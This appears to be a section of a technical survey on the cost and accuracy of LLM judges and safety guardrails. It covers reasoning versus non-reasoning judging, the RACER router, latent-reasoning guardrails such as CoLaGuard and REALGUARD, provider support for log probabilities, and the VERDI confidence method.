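Zhang and colleagues ran three Qwen3 judges in both modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The two prompts differed only in whether they asked for "a short explanation" or "an explanation". The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The token ratios come from a run in which the judges reasoned on at least 99.5% of items.

| Judge | Short explanation | Reasoning | Gain | Token ratio |
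|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 8.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

On all three benchmarks, reasoning raised accuracy most per token in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and lowered accuracy on some of them.

Two examples illustrate the pattern. In one, a pair of responses differed in how many factors of 7 they counted in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The non-reasoning judge preferred the more detailed response, whose count was wrong. The reasoning judge worked out 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the correct response. In the other, one response attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and both judges spotted the error immediately.

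In the third example, a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the reasoning judge reached the wrong answer through its reasoning, while the non-reasoning judge was right. However, the non-reasoning judge may have been right by luck, because it again partly credited the response for being more detailed.

The table also helps in choosing between reasoning and a larger judge. Qwen3-4B with reasoning is more accurate than Qwen3-8B without it. With a 2,000-token prompt and a short explanation of 100 tokens, the smaller model also needs less computation, because it uses about half as much per token, but it would still be slower. At the smaller sizes, the larger judge is the better choice, because Qwen3-4B without reasoning is more accurate than Qwen3-1.7B with it and writes far fewer tokens.

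A useful figure for deciding is the cost of each additional correct verdict:

cost per additional correct verdict = extra cost per item / gain in accuracy

At GPT-4.1's prices, 799 extra output tokens cost about one cent. Jayarao and colleagues measured a 19-point accuracy gain for Qwen3-4B on RewardBench's reasoning items, and at that rate each additional correct verdict would cost 5 cents. With a one-point gain, as on ordinary chat, it would cost 96 cents. That may still be cheap compared with a human reviewer, but it is expensive if the judge is scoring millions of responses to train another model.

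### A router that decides when to reason

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the two modes agreed. When both are right or both are wrong, reasoning uses more compute without improving accuracy. A router, a small model that picks the mode for each item, should therefore use reasoning only where it would correct the verdict.

A perfect router would also avoid the errors that reasoning introduces. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, these affected no more than 4% of the reasoning and difficult chat items, so most of the router's value would come from lower cost.

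The router in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, called RACER, is a small neural network. It receives numerical summaries (embeddings) of the question and the two responses and outputs the probability of using reasoning. Its basic goal is:

maximise average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ C

The router is trained to maximise accuracy minus λ times cost. A short answer has a cost of 1, and a reasoned answer's cost is its token count relative to the short answer's. The penalty λ rises while the router is over budget and falls towards zero when it is under budget.

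Future questions may differ from the training questions, so RACER prepares for a bad case. It considers every way of reweighting the training items that stays within a fixed distance of the original mix, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and optimises for the least favourable one. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case weights have a simple form:

weight for accuracy ∝ exp((average accuracy − accuracy on this item) / τ)

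weight for cost ∝ exp((cost of this item − average cost) / τ)

A smaller τ puts more weight on the worst items. With τ = 1, an item with a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as one with a right verdict, so a router that is right on 80% of items trains as if it were right on 60%.

Each kind of weighting helped in the situation it was meant for. With a budget of 2, Zhang and colleagues trained one router on items where reasoning was cheap and tested it on items where reasoning was more expensive. The cost-weighted version stayed within the budget but lost some accuracy. When reasoning was cheaper on the test items than on the training items, every version stayed within budget, and the accuracy-weighted version gave the best verdicts.

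The table compares RACER with three earlier routers at a budget of 4. It shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three benchmarks, with the actual cost in brackets. Of the earlier routers, the first looks up similar training items, the second uses matrix factorisation, and the third uses a statistical model from educational testing.

| Judge | RouterBench-KNN | RouteLLM-MF | M-IRT | RACER |
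|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.3 (2.6) | 69.4 (3.8) | 71.6 (3.4) | 72.2 (3.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.1 (2.5) | 84.7 (3.4) | 84.3 (2.7) | 85.8 (3.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 (2.6) | 88.2 (4.1) | 88.9 (3.4) | 90.0 (3.9) |

RACER is at most about one point more accurate than the best alternative, and it usually costs more. The fairest comparison is on Qwen3-4B, where RouteLLM-MF costs the same and is 1.1 points less accurate. Zhang and colleagues switched off the cost weighting for these benchmarks, so they don't test RACER's worst-case budget protection.

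Choosing items well matters more than these small leads suggest. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained to reason, RACER reached 79.4% at a cost of 2.05. Reasoning on randomly chosen items gave 73.0% at a cost of 2.44, and reasoning on every item gave 79.9% at 4.12.

The judge was no use as a router because, when prompted to decide whether a comparison needed reasoning, its answer was yes at least 99.5% of the time at all three Qwen3 sizes. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the obvious rule of reasoning only about mathematics and code, which might capture much of the benefit without any training. Villuri and colleagues' procedure, which generates text only when the first token is not a verdict, also needs no training.

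These figures don't include the router's own computation. In the benchmark tests, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the embeddings, and it has to process the question and both responses. For a 2,000-token prompt, that takes about as much computation as Qwen3-4B needs to process the prompt, and more than the router saves by skipping a few hundred tokens of reasoning. The router still saves sequential steps, and a smaller embedding model would reduce the added computation.

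The share of items that a router sends for reasoning largely determines the average delay. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a video safety filter with a fast and a slow stage. The fast stage, a single pass and a probe, takes 0.04 seconds. The slow stage takes about 5 seconds, including 4.4 for reasoning and the final prediction. If one video in five goes to the slow stage, the average is 0.04 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.04 seconds, nearly all of it from the slow stage.

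### Latency in safety classifiers

Delay matters most for guardrails, because a user may have to wait for the check before seeing a reply. Liu and colleagues measured how long several guardrails took per message when processing messages in batches of 8. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters. The F1 scores, in per cent, are for detecting harmful requests and harmful responses.

| Guardrail | Method | Requests | Responses | Time (ms) | Output tokens |
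|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Label only | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Label only | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 | 12 |
| ThinkGuard | Label, then optional explanation | 78.8 | 79.5 | 38 | 7 |
| GuardReasoner | Reasoning, then label | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 | 285 |
| CoLaGuard | Hidden-state reasoning | 79.4 | 81.7 | 59 | 13 |
| REALGUARD | Hidden-state reasoning | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 | 15 |

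GuardReasoner takes 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3 and scores 12 to 16 points higher. Reasoning can't explain the whole gap, since Qwen3Guard-Gen comes close to GuardReasoner's overall score without reasoning and takes less than a tenth of the time. The models also differ in their training data. Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores here use the looser of two ways of converting its labels. The stricter one lowers its request score to 76.5 and raises its response score to 81.3.

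*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) held the base model and the data fixed and found that reasoning helped. Llama-3.1-8B became a better guardrail, especially on harder test sets, when it was trained to write reasoning chains using examples from DeepSeek-R1. Na found no such gain with a 1-billion-parameter model, perhaps because a model that small learns less from the examples.

ThinkGuard avoids the delay by giving its label first. It can then generate an explanation on request, which takes another 1.45 seconds and comes too late to improve the label.

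### Reasoning in hidden states

CoLaGuard and REALGUARD are designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. When a model writes, it compresses its final activations (its hidden state) into one token at each step, and that token becomes the next input. These guardrails instead feed the hidden state straight back in. The steps still happen in sequence, but a few of them replace hundreds of words.

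Both guardrails learn this gradually. In Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, CoLaGuard first learns to write a full rationale before its label. Training then replaces the rationale with hidden steps, one part at a time, until six hidden steps stand in for all of it. Because a language model has learned to read tokens rather than its own hidden states, CoLaGuard mixes the two:

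next input = α × hidden state + (1 − α) × average embedding of the likely next tokens

During training, α falls from 1 to 0.6, and a small adapter then converts the mixture into a form the model can read more easily. Sai and colleagues report that CoLaGuard is 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner and uses 22.4 times fewer tokens. On harmful requests, its average F1 score is 84.2, compared with GuardReasoner's 84.4.

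The number of hidden steps REALGUARD runs varies by message. After each step it computes the probability of a marker that ends the reasoning, and it stops once this probability passes a threshold or it reaches a fixed limit on steps. The 8B version averages only 1.6 steps. It is trained further from GuardReasoner's weights, so its one-point lead over GuardReasoner in mean F1 may come as much from the extra training as from the hidden steps.

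Nobody can read a hidden state, so REALGUARD has a separate 1-billion-parameter model that writes an explanation on request. This takes about a quarter of a second for the 8B version. A language model rated up to 88% of these explanations acceptable. But the explaining model also receives the messages, so it can write a plausible explanation without accurately describing how the guardrail decided.

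These results come from assigning a few fixed labels to messages. Checking a long proof may take far more than six hidden steps, and hidden steps leave no written working that a person could search for mistakes.

### Which providers return log probabilities

A single-token readout is cheap only if the interface returns the probabilities. Several major providers have restricted them, mostly for their newer models.

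| Provider | Access in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | None |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the Gemini 3 models |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models; GPT-5.1 to 5.4 with reasoning switched off |
| xAI | All models available through OpenRouter in 2025 |
| Open-weight models | Some hosting services, and always on one's own hardware |

Qi and colleagues listed Anthropic as returning no log probabilities as of March 2026, and Anthropic's documentation supports this. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its guide to running programs written for OpenAI's interface on Claude, states that Claude's interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. The Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log probabilities in the reply as always empty. A program that requests them may therefore run without an error and receive nothing.

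Google withdrew log probabilities from its newer Gemini models less than a year after announcing them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. By April 2026, a user in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* was getting an error for requests that had previously worked. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, and a reply said it was intended for all 3.X models. Methods that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's probabilities, such as *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, therefore can't simply move to a newer Gemini model.

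OpenAI's support for log probabilities is less consistent. According to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, its reasoning models have not returned them since o1-preview. Later models do so if the user sets reasoning effort to "none". Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned the probability of the generated token, but that requests for two or more alternatives often failed on 5.2 and 5.4. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page states that support differs between models, so anyone building an evaluator has to test the exact model they plan to use.

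The probability of the written token is enough for some purposes. If a judge writes A with probability 0.9, B can have at most 0.1. Computing an expected score on a scale from 1 to 5 also requires the probabilities of the other scores.

Open-weight models are the safest choice, but not every host supports them fully. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities. Some hosts also don't allow a verdict without reasoning. According to Cerebras's documentation, users can hide GLM 5.3 Flash's reasoning but can't switch it off. The model still generates the reasoning tokens and Cerebras counts them, so a one-letter reply can cost as much as a page of text.

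If no probabilities are available, the written reasoning can supply a confidence estimate. Qi and colleagues' method, VERDI, has the judge check each claim in a text against a source and then give a verdict. VERDI measures how many of the judge's steps agree with the verdict, how evenly the claims split, and how many of the judge's quotations appear in the source. A logistic regression trained on labeled examples combines these measures with simpler features such as length to estimate confidence, without another call to the judge.

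On three public fact-checking tasks, VERDI predicted GPT-4.1-mini's errors with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91, compared with 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51 for the verdict token's probability. With GPT-5.4-mini and three of the company's own criteria, sending the least certain 18 to 23% of verdicts to a person caught 71 to 88% of the errors. The method depends on having claims to check. When GPT-4.1-mini judged whether a text overpromised, VERDI's AUROC was 0.46, worse than chance, compared with 0.60 for the token probability and 0.74 for the judge's stated confidence.
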